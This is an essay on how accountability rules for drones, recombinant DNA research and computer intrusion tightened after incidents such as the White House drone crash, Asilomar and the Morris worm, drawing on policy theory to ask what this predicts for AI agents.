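# How rules for new technologies tightened after incidents, and what this predicts for AI agents

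## What it means for a norm to tighten, and how incidents can cause it

People who cause accidents with a new technology are often treated leniently at first. They explain, apologise and carry on, because no rule covers what happened or because nobody wants to enforce the rule that does. Some years later, the same kind of mistake can bring a fine, a lawsuit or a prison sentence. The change often follows an accident or a scandal, as it did in genetic engineering, computing, finance and transport. It is not yet clear whether or when this will happen with AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps, such as running code or using websites, with little supervision.

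Norms for drones tightened within a single decade. In the early hours of 26 January 2015, a man in downtown Washington was flying a borrowed quadcopter around his apartment and outside his window when he lost control of it. It climbed to about 100 feet and headed west. He knew the battery was running out, expected it to crash somewhere over the Mall, and went to bed. The drone came down on the White House grounds, and he reported himself to the Secret Service after seeing the news. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Columbia declined to charge him and left any penalty to the aviation regulator (*U.S. Attorney's Office Will Not Pursue Charges Against Man Whose Errant Drone*, 2015).

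On 9 January 2025 a computer game developer launched a drone from the roof of a car park in Santa Monica to look at the damage from the Palisades wildfire. He lost sight of it, and it hit a firefighting plane, leaving a hole of about three by six inches in the left wing and grounding the plane for four days. He too apologized. The judge sentenced him to two weeks in prison, a $9,500 fine and $147,000 in restitution, and said that deterring others required time in custody, although that is unusual for a misdemeanor (Courthouse News, *LA County man gets two weeks over drone crash into Palisades firefighting plane*, 2025).

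The second flight was worse than the first: it caused damage during an emergency, in airspace closed to drones, and the pilot did not come forward on his own. But the law had also changed. In 2015, prosecutors had no criminal law specific to unsafe drone flying. Congress created the offence to which the second pilot pleaded guilty in October 2018 (note to *18 USC 39B*).

### Terms and a scale

An accountability norm is a shared expectation or rule about who must answer for harm done with a technology, and how. It can be a statute or an unwritten understanding, such as one among engineers that whoever crashes a colleague's computer must apologize and fix it. A norm tightens when the consequences become more severe or apply to people who used to escape them.

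A triggering incident is an event that comes before stricter rules and that the people who made those rules cite as a reason for them. The White House crash came before the offence of 2018, but it would count as the trigger only if the lawmakers had cited it.

Response lag is the time from an incident to a given response, such as the first binding rule or the first penalty. The response has to be specified because lags vary widely. Prosecutors took 51 days to decide whether to bring charges over the White House drone, while a legislature can easily take years to pass a law.

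The scale below ranks responses from mildest to strictest so that we can compare cases as different as a pause among biologists and a fine on a trading firm. It does not come from a statute or established theory. Drones provide an example of every step.

1. Apology: the operator of the White House drone apologised through his lawyer to the president and the president's family, as KPBS reported in *No Charges For Operator Of Drone That Crashed At White House* (2015).
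2. Voluntary restraint: after that crash the manufacturer, DJI, issued a software update to keep its drones out of restricted airspace, according to AVweb's *Federal Employee Won't Be Charged In White House Drone Crash*.
3. Duty to report or register: a US federal rule of December 2015 told owners of small drones to register with the government.
4. Duty of care with penalties: the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, can fine someone who flies a drone carelessly or recklessly.
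5. Liability to victims: the pilot of 2025 had to cover the repair of the plane and the rent that Los Angeles County paid for it while it stood idle.
6. Prior approval or ban: the FAA had temporarily prohibited drone flights near the Los Angeles fires.
7. Personal criminal liability: under the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, a person who recklessly interferes with an aircraft carrying people, and so puts them in imminent danger, faces up to a year in prison, or up to ten years if someone dies or suffers serious injury.

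The ranking is rough, since a ban on flying near a wildfire barely affects a hobbyist, while liability to victims can bankrupt a company. One episode can also involve several steps, as the collision of 2025 did. Rules within the same step can also differ. Liability to victims may depend on negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable care, or it may be strict, meaning it applies even to someone who took such care. For most crimes, a prosecutor must also prove intent, knowledge or recklessness (the mental element, or *mens rea*). The drone offence of 2018 requires at least recklessness, so a careful pilot who has bad luck does not commit it.

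### How an incident can change a rule

Officials face far more problems than they have time to deal with. The political scientist John Kingdon began with that fact in a 1984 book, and his account is still the usual starting point. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) describes its three "streams", which run through a political system more or less independently. The first is problems, the conditions that people have come to think government should fix. The second is proposals, which analysts and specialists refine whether or not anybody is asking for them. The third is politics in the ordinary sense of elections, interest groups, and the public mood.

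Rules change when a recognized problem, a ready proposal and political support come together. An accident leads officials to see a condition they had tolerated as a problem. An advocate, whom Kingdon calls a policy entrepreneur, presents an existing proposal as the solution. Political leaders find that there is support for acting, or at least that opposition has subsided. These conditions open a "policy window", which closes soon if nobody gets the proposal adopted.

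Because policy windows are short, the winning proposal will often be older than the incident. If Kingdon is right, the proposals already circulating before an incident are a good guide to the rule that will follow it.

Even when an incident gets attention and leads to hearings and drafts, the drafts can stall. Signé describes later work by Herweg and colleagues that splits the window in two. In the first, a problem and a proposal come together and produce a bill or a draft rule. In the second, party numbers and veto powers determine whether it passes.

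Thomas Birkland, who studied disasters such as oil spills and earthquakes, defined a potential focusing event as one that is sudden and relatively rare (quoted in *During Disaster*, DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021). It also does harm or reveals the possibility of harm, and the harm falls, or could fall, on a particular place or community. Finally, the public and policymakers learn of the event at virtually the same time. This timing matters because people who would rather keep the issue quiet have no chance to act first.

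Birkland (2019), in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, describes what tends to happen after an incident. Dramatic pictures and sympathetic victims bring press coverage, nearly all of it bad for the existing policy. Some groups then present the event as a failure of that policy and propose a remedy, often arguing that it would have prevented the event or reduced the harm. Their opponents try to delay a decision, because the longer the debate lasts, the more the alarm fades and the more visible the costs of the remedy become.

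The definition includes the word "potential" because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention an event will draw. Birkland calls the theory "entirely retrodictive", meaning that it works backwards from effects that can be observed only later. Events that draw a lot of attention also have a mixed record of producing new law. DeLeo and colleagues credit the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska with ending a long deadlock in Congress and producing the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. School shootings in the United States get at least as much attention but seldom lead to new law, because each side fills the debate with its own account of the problem. DeLeo and colleagues also cite research by O'Donovan suggesting that single events tend not to open policy windows until experience of similar events has built up. Birkland has since described his own early theory as too mechanistic. In his later view,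 an event can break a deadlock or speed up a trend, but does not create a policy by itself.

Some conditions seem to make an incident more likely to lead to tighter rules. Signé's summary of Birkland's work lists existing public interest in the subject, clarity about what caused the harm, and organised groups ready to campaign. Framing also matters. Research by Schiff, which Signé also reviews, found that attention to AI on social media preceded attention in the US Congress when people were discussing the economics of AI, but not when they were discussing its ethics. An incident that people describe as a loss of money or jobs may therefore draw more attention from Congress than one they describe as a moral failure, though a result about general attention may not apply to accidents.

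Kingdon and Birkland say less about why rules can stay unchanged for decades beforehand. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones built their theory of punctuated equilibrium around that question. *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics* (Baumgartner and Jones, 2000) attributes the quiet periods to "policy monopolies", in which a small circle of agencies and experts controls a subject. The circle can draw on a flattering public image, such as cheap energy or medical progress, and a settled idea of who is entitled to take part, so it can dismiss critics as uninformed or irresponsible. Outside pressure produces counter-pressure, and policy returns to roughly where it was.

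The break begins when the subject's public image worsens. A committee, court or agency that had stayed away then claims some authority over the subject. Its involvement brings more criticism, which damages the image further and draws in other institutions. Baumgartner and Jones found this spiral in the history of nuclear power, pesticides and smoking in the United States.

They attribute its speed to politicians' changing expectations of one another. Politicians have limited time, so they avoid causes that seem unlikely to succeed. A shocking event may not change a politician's opinion of the danger, but it can still change their estimate of how many others are about to act. When many people revise that estimate in the same week, a measure that had been stuck for years can pass quickly. The resulting agencies and procedures usually remain after the excitement dies down, so we should expect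 rules made this way to last too.

The three accounts are compatible but emphasize different factors. Under Kingdon's account, a long lag suggests that no proposal was ready, while under Baumgartner and Jones's, it suggests that the incumbents were strong. All three are better at explaining past changes than at forecasting new ones, which is a weakness when applying them to AI agents.

### Why tolerance comes first

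Early leniency is partly justified, because the harms are usually small and often fall on the people doing the experimenting. Shoch and Hupp (1982) give an example in *The "Worm" Programs* from Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. They had written "worms", programs that copied themselves onto idle computers across the office network to share out a large computation. One night they left a small one running. By morning dozens of machines had crashed, some of them behind locked doors, and when a machine was restarted, the worm took it over and crashed it again.

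Shoch and Hupp had worried about something like this and had built in an emergency stop, a special message that told every copy to halt. It worked, and left 100 dead machines around the building. They tell the story as an embarrassing anecdote. Their remedy was a "worm watcher", a program that monitored the network and could shut down any worm that grew too large. A regulator would probably have added little, because the people who had caused the trouble understood it best and the machines belonged to their own employer. Leaving precautions to the developers works much less well once a technology affects strangers, who have no say in those precautions and no easy way to complain.

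Another reason is that an official who bans a young technology or requires a licence for it gives up uncertain benefits to prevent harms that nobody has yet seen. Existing rules may also fit the technology badly. KPBS quoted the *New York Times* as reporting that the White House case had vexed prosecutors because the laws protecting the airspace there dated from when aircraft had pilots on board.

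David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, turned this difficulty into a general argument in 1980. Early in a technology's life, people can still change its course, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. Later they do know, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, explains that control is harder by then because people and institutions have arranged their behaviour around the technology, and because groups with an interest in its survival resist control.

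Collingridge thought people could manage the dilemma by keeping several technical options open, preferring decisions they could later correct, and being wary of systems that depend on a few very large units. Genus and Stirling complain, with some justification, that writers cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with this advice.

An incident eases both sides of the dilemma. It shows people the harm and temporarily weakens the technology's defenders. That would explain why so much regulation comes only after an incident. The drawbacks are that somebody has to suffer the harm first, and that lawmakers in a hurry may write a rule that addresses only the last accident.

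### The questions for each case

Anyone who looks only at technologies whose rules tightened will find that incidents are powerful. A fair comparison therefore also needs large incidents after which little changed, and it needs the same questions for every case:

1. What did people tolerate before? Without this there is no way to tell whether a norm moved.
2. What happened, and was it sudden and public enough to count as a potential focusing event?
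3. Who suffered the harm: the experimenters themselves, paying customers, or strangers who had agreed to nothing?
4. Who responded? It may have been the profession, the company, a regulator, a court or a legislature.
5. How fast did each response come?
6. What rule did they choose, where does it stand on the scale, and did the proposal exist before the incident?
7. Did anyone later relax it?

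## Recombinant DNA: rules written before any accident, 1973 to 1982

Strict rules for genetic engineering came before the technology had hurt anybody. Biologists asked for them in response to a planned experiment and a talk at a summer conference two years later. The National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, made them a condition of its grants, and by 1982 it had withdrawn most of the rules.

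### The experiment that Berg postponed

Recombinant DNA is DNA that a scientist has joined from different sources outside a living cell. Singer (1977), in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines*, describes the usual procedure, which starts with a vector, a small piece of DNA that can copy itself inside a cell. The vector may be a virus or a plasmid, a ring of DNA that bacteria carry apart from their chromosome. An enzyme cuts the vector open, leaving "sticky" ends. The same enzyme cuts DNA from another species, such as a toad or a fly, leaving matching ends, so the two pieces stick together. A second enzyme seals the joins. The scientist then puts the new molecule into a host cell, which copies it. The usual host was *E. coli*, a species of bacterium that also lives in the human gut.

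Until the 1970s, laboratories mostly decided for themselves how to handle such material. Donald Fredrickson directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, during most of the dispute. His *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) describes researchers handling viruses on open benches and sucking up cultures by mouth, with a cotton plug in the tube for protection. Many molecular biologists had little training in dangerous germs.

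Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, wanted to find out whether a virus could carry a foreign gene into animal cells. He chose SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters and was already notorious for contaminating some lots of early polio vaccine. Berg planned to join its DNA to *E. coli* genes carried by a virus that infects bacteria. His student Janet Mertz also wondered whether bacteria would copy the SV40 DNA. In June 1971 she described the plan at a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, and Robert Pollack, a microbiologist there, telephoned Berg to object.

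Pollack worried that the tumour virus's genes would get into a bacterium that can live in people. A laboratory worker might swallow a few of these bacteria, which might survive in the gut or pass the new genes to the bacteria already there. The genes could then spread from person to person and perhaps cause cancer. Accounts differ on whether Berg meant to put the hybrid into bacteria. Fredrickson writes that he did, while the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* states that he did not. In any case, Berg could not be certain that the staff were safe, and by the autumn he had postponed the work.

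The postponement hurt Mertz more than Berg. In the summer of 1973 John Morrow, a fellow student in the laboratory, carried out an important gene-cloning experiment with Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). Mertz could not do it because of the worries about biohazards.

Evidence about the tumour viruses was fairly reassuring. In January 1973 about 100 scientists reviewed it at a meeting Berg had arranged and found no case of a known virus causing cancer in people. The millions who had received contaminated polio vaccine showed no change in cancer rates, although the scientists wanted a fuller search. But by then Boyer and Cohen were making it much easier to combine genes from any two organisms.

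### From a letter to a moratorium

In June 1973, Boyer told a conference in New Hampshire about joining two plasmids that carried resistance to different antibiotics. Someone in the audience called out, "Now we can combine any DNA." Two researchers from Cambridge, England, asked the chairs, Maxine Singer of NIH and Dieter Söll of Yale, to make time to discuss the hazards. The next morning, after about half an hour, the participants voted to alert the National Academy of Sciences. In their draft letter, Singer and Söll (1973) warned of new viruses "with biological activity of unpredictable nature" and asked for a committee that could recommend guidelines. *Science* published the final version that September.

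The Academy turned to Berg, who gathered six colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on 17 April 1974. Berg later recalled one of them, Norton Zinder, saying that if they had any guts they would tell people not to do these experiments. They did so in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), a letter that *Science* printed on 26 July. The letter asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. Type 1 would give bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, that they did not already have. Type 2 would link DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or to other viral DNA. The letter also asked NIH to set up an advisory committee and called for an international meeting early in 1975.

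The eleven signatories included Boyer and Cohen, who had the most to lose. The group admitted that it was acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that worthwhile research would suffer. Reactions were mixed. Ephraim Anderson, a British specialist in plasmids, complained to *Nature* that the statement was pompous. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama sent colleagues a 16-page memorandum promising to stop and asking for tighter restrictions.

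Scientists everywhere seem to have kept to the moratorium. Cook-Deegan, in *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, knows of no violation. But it was a modest test of restraint, because the pause covered only some experiments and was expected to last only until a planned meeting. The scientists it bound also knew one another, and all gave up the same chance to get ahead.

### Asilomar

About 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre on the Californian coast from 24 to 27 February 1975. About 90 were American, and the rest came from 12 other countries. Berg drew up the final invitation list. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they file no stories until the meeting ended.

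Technical talks took up most of the first three days, and specialists in each field suspected that outsiders were about to restrict their work. The plasmid specialists proposed an elaborate scheme of precautions. The virologists argued in two pages that existing rules for tumour viruses would mostly be enough, though one member, Andrew Lewis, dissented. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, now wanted the moratorium lifted without the categorical restrictions the plasmid group proposed, and Singer asked what had changed in six months.

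Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England, did the most to break this deadlock. He promoted "biological containment", which meant breeding bacteria and vectors too weak to survive outside the laboratory. More experiments could go ahead if the organisms would be harmless once they escaped. Some participants worked late that night and had designed a safer virus by morning.

On the third evening, a panel of lawyers explained what the legal consequences might be if someone got hurt. Roger Dworkin of Indiana University explained negligence and strict liability to the scientists, and suggested that the Secretary of Labor might end up with the final say over their experiments. According to Fredrickson, this made the scientists more determined to show that they could finish the job themselves.

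The organisers wrote a statement overnight and put it to a vote just before lunch on the last day. Four or five people voted against it, including Watson, Cohen and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg. Cohen objected to approving a text without seeing the final wording.

Participants at the Asilomar conference agreed to match precautions to the estimated danger. The published version of their statement, *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), sorted experiments into four levels of risk and advised against a few altogether, such as cloning toxin genes. Berg and colleagues wanted precautions to be strictest at first and to change as knowledge improved. The day after the conference, NIH's new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee adopted the provisional statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories.

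### The NIH Guidelines and the people they bound

NIH issued its Guidelines on 23 June 1976, three years after Boyer's talk. NIH (1976) described them as stricter than the Asilomar recommendations. They temporarily prohibited six kinds of experiment, including using DNA from the most dangerous germs, cloning genes for very powerful toxins, and releasing an engineered organism into the environment. For all other experiments, the Guidelines specified a level of physical containment (P) and, where *E. coli* was the host, a level of biological containment (EK).

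| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| P1 | Standard good practice for handling microbes |
| P2 | Extra precautions, for instance against creating airborne droplets |
| P3 | Lower air pressure in the laboratory than in the building around it |
| P4 | Airlocks, protective clothing and showers on leaving, as for the deadliest known germs |
| EK1 | The standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, K-12, which rarely settles in the gut |
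| EK2 | A weakened system, with about one bacterium in 100 million expected to survive outside the laboratory |
| EK3 | An EK2 system that has also passed tests in animals |

Most of the physical precautions were already used for known diseases, and Singer points out that the equipment was not new. This fits Kingdon's account of ready-made proposals. Biological containment was the main novelty.

The Guidelines in effect required university scientists with NIH grants to get approval before an experiment, and banned the most dangerous experiments outright, but they were only advice for companies. NIH had no general power to regulate laboratories, so its only real sanction was to withhold money. Other federal agencies agreed to impose the same terms on the researchers they funded, but a company that paid for its own research had no grant to lose. When Boyer's laboratory engineered bacteria to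 make the hormone somatostatin in 1977, it sent NIH no safety agreement, on the ground that the company Genentech had paid for the work.

Most firms chose to comply, according to *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a briefing for Congress (Johnson, 1982). But in a March 1977 letter, Singer had urged that the Guidelines apply to all such research, including research in industry (Singer, 1977). Researchers could also avoid national rules by working abroad. In 1978, a Harvard team led by Walter Gilbert took its attempt to make human insulin in bacteria to England because the rules there were looser. The attempt failed because a speck of dried rat DNA on the glassware had contaminated the human material, according to the Harvard Crimson's *Sorry, It Sort of Leaked* (1978).

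### Cambridge and Congress

The Guidelines did not end the dispute over safety in Cambridge, Massachusetts, the home of Harvard and MIT. After a public debate, the city banned the research until its council and citizens were satisfied that it could continue safely. A citizens' committee investigated, and the council lifted the ban early in 1977. Several other local governments also imposed moratoria.

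On 7 March 1977 the mayor of Cambridge, Alfred Vellucci, went to a symposium at the National Academy of Sciences in Washington to complain that he hadn't been invited and to ask who would control recombinant DNA research. Protesters in the hall sang "We shall not be cloned". It looked like the start of the spiral that Baumgartner and Jones describe, with city councils and Congress claiming authority over the biologists' work. Singer also warned in her letter that month that local control would produce a confusing mix of different rules.

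Congress seemed certain to act. Two bills were before it at the time of the symposium, and fourteen more followed over the next few years. They ranged from a complete moratorium to licences for laboratories and researchers. Four committees held long hearings in 1977. The two main bills, S. 1217 in the Senate and H.R. 11192 in the House, got through full committee, but neither reached the floor.

Cook-Deegan gives several reasons why the bills failed. NIH's committee had begun to work and was about to add members from outside science. Scientists increasingly agreed that an accidental epidemic was very unlikely, and they had evidence that bacteria exchange genes in nature. The cloning of the insulin and growth hormone genes in 1977 showed politicians that the research could have benefits. Harlyn Halvorson, a former president of the American Society for Microbiology, also led a vigorous lobbying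 campaign against the bills. In terms of Herweg's two windows, a problem had been joined to a proposal to produce a draft law, but the draft then lost the support it needed to pass, and no accident occurred to restore that support.

### The first breaches

A breach that might have restored it had already happened, but almost nobody knew. In January 1977 NIH's advisory committee provisionally approved a new plasmid, pBR322, but the NIH director still had to certify it before researchers could use it. Boyer telephoned the news to UCSF, where Axel Ullrich, a German researcher who had been in the United States for six months, thought the plasmid was cleared for use. He used it to clone the rat insulin gene, the first mammalian gene to be cloned. A colleague, Peter Seeburg, made the same mistake with the growth hormone gene.

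On 4 February people in the laboratory learned that nobody had certified the plasmid. The work continued for about another month. William Rutter, the department head, then made an informal call to NIH's deputy director, and on 19 March Ullrich destroyed the bacteria. The team repeated the cloning with a certified plasmid and announced its success at a press conference in May, without mentioning the violation. The violation became public only on 30 September, when Nicholas Wade reported it in *Science*.

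The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) repeated the researchers' claim that they had destroyed the material as soon as they realised their error. A federal court rejected that claim in 1995, in a patent dispute with the drug company Eli Lilly. It found that the researchers had knowingly continued the work after 4 February, kept the DNA, and published data from it as if they had used the certified plasmid. The court declared the university's patent unenforceable for that reason, but an appeals court reversed this part of the ruling in 1997.

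In 1977 the researchers faced only minor consequences. They had to destroy some bacteria and endure a hostile Senate hearing, at which the chairman, Adlai Stevenson III, warned that they would be to blame for any new law. NIH and the university both investigated and took no further action. It helped that the plasmid was safe. NIH certified it on 7 July, and tests suggested it was safer than the alternatives the rules allowed.

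Charles Thomas of Harvard Medical School, who had called the dangers imaginary, arguably fared worse. An environmental group discovered that NIH had no safety agreement on file for his laboratory, and NIH suspended his grants for recombinant work for five months before concluding that he had followed the safety rules throughout.

Cook-Deegan thinks Congress might have passed a stricter law if the UCSF violation had become public in the spring of 1977. That is plausible, since the bills were at their strongest then and Congress was being asked to trust scientists to police themselves. But people did not learn of the violation suddenly and all at once, as they do with what Birkland calls focusing events. Insiders knew about it six months before everyone else, and by the time the news spread, the alarm was already fading.

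The first serious penalty followed an experiment on people. Martin Cline, a blood specialist at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), wanted to treat inherited blood disorders by inserting working genes into patients' cells. He applied to UCLA's ethics committee in May 1979. All four outside experts who reviewed the plan thought it premature. In July 1980, while the application was still undecided, Cline treated a 21-year-old woman in Israel and a 16-year-old girl in Italy, both with the blood disease thalassaemia. The committee rejected the plan the day after the second treatment ended.

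Cline had assured the Israeli hospital and both patients that the treatment would involve no recombinant DNA, but then used it. When rumours spread and an NIH ethicist telephoned him, Cline denied having done the experiments. The *Los Angeles Times* broke the story that October. Neither patient seems to have benefited from the treatment, and both lived for more than a decade afterwards with the help of other therapies.

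The Harvard Crimson's *UCLA to Investigate Geneticist* (1980) reported that UCLA had asked Cline to step down temporarily as head of its blood and cancer division. He later resigned the post. In January 1982 NIH withheld $162,283 of continuing funds for one of his grants and put conditions on the others. For three years it also gave its reviewers the investigators' report with any new application. Cline appealed, arguing that the UCLA committee had been slow and lacked expertise, and that ordinary DNA, which no guideline covered, would have had much the same biological effect. The Departmental Appeals Board rejected the appeal in *UCLA School of Medicine, DAB No. 340* (1982), reasoning that a later claim that nobody was in danger did not address the concern that unreviewed work might be dangerous.

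Cline's most serious offence was breaking the older rules that protected human subjects, and the response might have been as firm without the DNA Guidelines. The penalty still damaged his career, and the case led NIH's committee to start reviewing human gene therapy, the field of the trial in which Jesse Gelsinger died in 1999.

### Relaxing the rules

By the time NIH punished Cline it had dismantled much of the system for ordinary laboratory work. Johnson lists the steps:

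- December 1978: NIH issued revised Guidelines with a public procedure for changing them, and added 14 members to the committee, six of whom were not biologists.
- January 1980: it lowered the physical containment for many experiments with *E. coli* K-12, the strain used in about 80% of studies. Many researchers now had to notify only a local committee.
- November 1980: it lowered containment requirements further.
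- July 1981: it exempted most work with K-12 and a few other hosts.
- April 1982: it kept the remaining rules compulsory for institutions with NIH funding, but required prior review only for certain experiments.

Some of the people who had called for caution wanted to loosen the rules further. In 1981 David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter and helped organise Asilomar, proposed with Allan Campbell that the Guidelines become a voluntary code without penalties. The committee rejected the proposal and in February 1982 voted 17 to 3 for a compulsory version.

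Evidence about the risks, as well as the lack of accidents, supported relaxing the rules. Specialists at a 1977 conference in Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that K-12 was very unlikely to turn into a dangerous gut germ or to pass on harmful genes. Biologists also discovered that bacteria and animal cells translate genes in fundamentally different ways, so a stray piece of animal DNA was less likely to do anything in a bacterium. NIH first relaxed the rules for K-12, for which the evidence was strongest.

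It is harder to say whether the original rules were too strict. Fredrickson came to think that they had held back the research that could have measured the risk. LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served three terms on the NIH committee, is less critical in the foreword to Fredrickson's later memoir. He thinks the rules delayed the field by two or three years at most, and that the real flaw was that the 1976 version had no clear procedure for revision. On that view, the scientists came close to following Collingridge's advice, because they made a decision early, while it was easy to make, and in a form that they could reverse once they knew more.

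### How far it was self-regulation

Scientists' own restraint started the system, but grant conditions and the prospect of a law helped keep it going. From 1976 compliance was a condition of public funding, and NIH funded most of the research. Scientists also knew that Congress might impose something worse. According to Cook-Deegan, Fredrickson used that threat, telling researchers who disliked the NIH committee to consider the alternative. The National Library of Medicine's description of a scientific community regulating itself is therefore accurate for the 1974 moratorium, but less accurate for what followed.

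On the third morning of Asilomar, participants received an open letter from Science for the People, a group of activist scientists, arguing that molecular biologists could not regulate this work wisely on their own and that the moratorium should continue until the public had a say. The conference never formally discussed it. Walters considers the narrow guest list minor compared with the achievement of getting scientists to raise the alarm at all, and points out that NIH's committee later met in public. That is a fair reply about the safety of the rules, but the committee did not include a broad range of outsiders until the end of 1978, after the dispute in Cambridge and prodding from the cabinet secretary responsible for NIH. What happened in Cambridge is also evidence against the fear that laypeople would simply stop the research, since the city council let it resume after a citizens' committee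 had looked into it.

The organisers had also defined the subject narrowly. Their final statement covers keeping organisms inside laboratories, but not whether anyone should alter human genes, as He Jiankui did in embryos decades later. This narrow scope is defensible because the participants barely reached agreement on containment in three and a half days and had no special authority on the ethics of changing people. But it meant that no comparable body had settled the ethical questions when Cline went ahead in 1980.

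The statement also does not mention biological weapons. In June 1982, NIH's committee voted against adding a ban on using recombinant DNA to develop them, because the international convention of 1972 already prohibited such weapons. The decision was legally reasonable but gave weak protection, since the Soviet Union had joined the convention and was secretly violating it. When scientists returned to Asilomar in February 2025 for the fiftieth anniversary, the organisers put biological weapons on the programme.

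## Computer intrusion: the Morris worm of 1988 and the law that followed

Computer intrusion was already a federal crime before the Morris worm. In 1984 Congress made it illegal to break into certain computers, and in 1986 it widened the offence. In November 1988 the worm, a program written by a graduate student, overwhelmed thousands of machines on the early internet. Prosecutors used the existing law to convict him, and an appeals court ruled that an intruder could be guilty of causing damage without having meant to cause any.

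### Break-ins before 1988

Breaking into a computer was once a way to show talent. Spafford (1989) recalled in *The Internet Worm* that some senior professionals had started their careers by breaking into computers at their colleges or workplaces. Virus writers did not always expect trouble either. The "Pakistani Brain" virus of 1986, which spread on floppy disks, carried the address and telephone number of the two brothers who first distributed it.

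The internet of 1988 linked about 60,000 computers, mostly for research, and relied heavily on trust. GAO's *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a report by Congress's audit agency, describes how users could let people log in without a password from computers they had listed as trusted. No organisation was in charge of the whole network. The people who managed individual machines were often researchers doing it part-time, and some had little interest in security.

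Attitudes outside the profession had begun to change in 1983. A group of young people in Milwaukee, who called themselves the 414s after the local area code, broke into dozens of computers, including machines at a New York cancer centre and at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons. The film *WarGames*, in which a teenager with a home computer nearly starts a nuclear war, was in cinemas that summer. In September, one of the group, 17-year-old Neal Patrick, told Congress that he had first questioned the ethics of what he was doing when the FBI came to his door. Most of the group escaped prosecution. No federal law covered the break-ins, so those who pleaded guilty admitted only to making harassing telephone calls.

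Congress passed a computer crime law in October 1984. It mainly protected government computers, secret information and financial records. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986 extended it and added the offence that prosecutors later used against the worm's author. That offence applied to anyone who broke into a "federal interest computer" and caused losses of $1,000 or more. The term covered computers used by the government or a bank, and any computer involved in a crime that spanned more than one state. By 1989, 48 states had computer crime laws of their own.

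The 414s' break-ins are therefore more likely than the worm to have triggered the law, and the film *WarGames* probably contributed. The House committee that handled the 1984 bill discussed the film in its report.

### What the worm did

Robert Tappan Morris was a first-year doctoral student at Cornell University and the son of the chief scientist at the National Computer Security Center, part of the National Security Agency. According to the Second Circuit's appeal decision in his case, *United States v. Morris* (1991), he wanted to show how poor network security was. He meant his worm to spread widely while using so little of each computer's time that nobody would notice. On the evening of 2 November 1988 he released it from a machine at MIT to hide that it came from Cornell.

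The worm got into computers through flaws in two common programs, by guessing passwords, and by exploiting lists of trusted computers. It caused harm because Morris misjudged how much it would copy itself. It did not destroy or alter any files.

Morris knew that several copies on one computer would slow it down and give the worm away, so he had the worm check whether a machine already held a copy. But a defender could have made a clean machine appear infected, so he had the worm copy itself anyway one time in seven. He badly underestimated how often copies would reach the same machine. If copies reached an infected computer 70 times, it would gain about ten extra copies on average, each searching for more computers to enter. Morris had counted on people switching their computers off every week or two, which would have cleared the copies, but many machines seized up within hours.

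Spafford, a computer scientist at Purdue University who studied the program's code, describes the rule slightly differently. In his account, one copy in seven never checked for others, and copies that were due to quit kept working for a while first. He also found no way to halt the worm once it was loose, whereas the Xerox researchers whose much smaller worm had got out of control some years earlier had built in an emergency stop.

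Morris soon saw what was happening and contacted a friend at Harvard. They sent out an anonymous message explaining how to kill the worm, but the network was so clogged that it arrived too late. Programmers at the University of California, Berkeley, had published a first set of countermeasures by five the next morning, and most sites were clean by Friday evening. Many had disconnected from the network to protect themselves, which made it harder for them to receive the fix. Some were still offline more than three weeks later.

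The usual figure of 6,000 infected computers is a rough guess. Someone at MIT estimated that the worm had reached 10 per cent of the machines there, and the press reportedly applied that share to the whole internet. GAO pointed out that other sites had different proportions of vulnerable machines. A Harvard researcher who questioned users across the network thought the true number was between 1,000 and 3,000.

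Estimates of the cost are even less certain. The same researcher put it between $100,000 and $10 million, nearly all of it in staff time and lost computing time. An association of computer security companies claimed $96 million, but its members stood to gain business if people believed that figure. Whatever the total, the worm harmed strangers who had not agreed to take part in an experiment.

### An emergency team without powers

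Programmers stopped the worm mostly through personal contacts, and many people did not know whom to call or which fixes to trust. In the quickest official response, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the military agency that had sponsored the internet's development, set up the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh.

Accounts of how long it took to create a coordination centre vary from days to weeks because some count to the decision and others to the announcement. Government and university experts met on 8 November to review the attack, and Castro (1988) passed on their call for a centre available around the clock in *Recommendations from the 8 November 1988 Post Mortem of the Virus Propagation*. On 14 November, 12 days after the worm's release, a DARPA official and the head of Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute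 agreed to create one, according to Claims Journal's *Carnegie Mellon Team has Fought Computer Viruses Since 1988* (2015). The Pentagon announced it on 6 December, 34 days after the release, according to the date on the press release reprinted by the hacker magazine Phrack (1988).

Spafford instead writes that DARPA acted because an intruder broke into a military network on 29 November, so soon after the worm. That break-in cannot have prompted an agreement made two weeks earlier, but it may have sped up the announcement.

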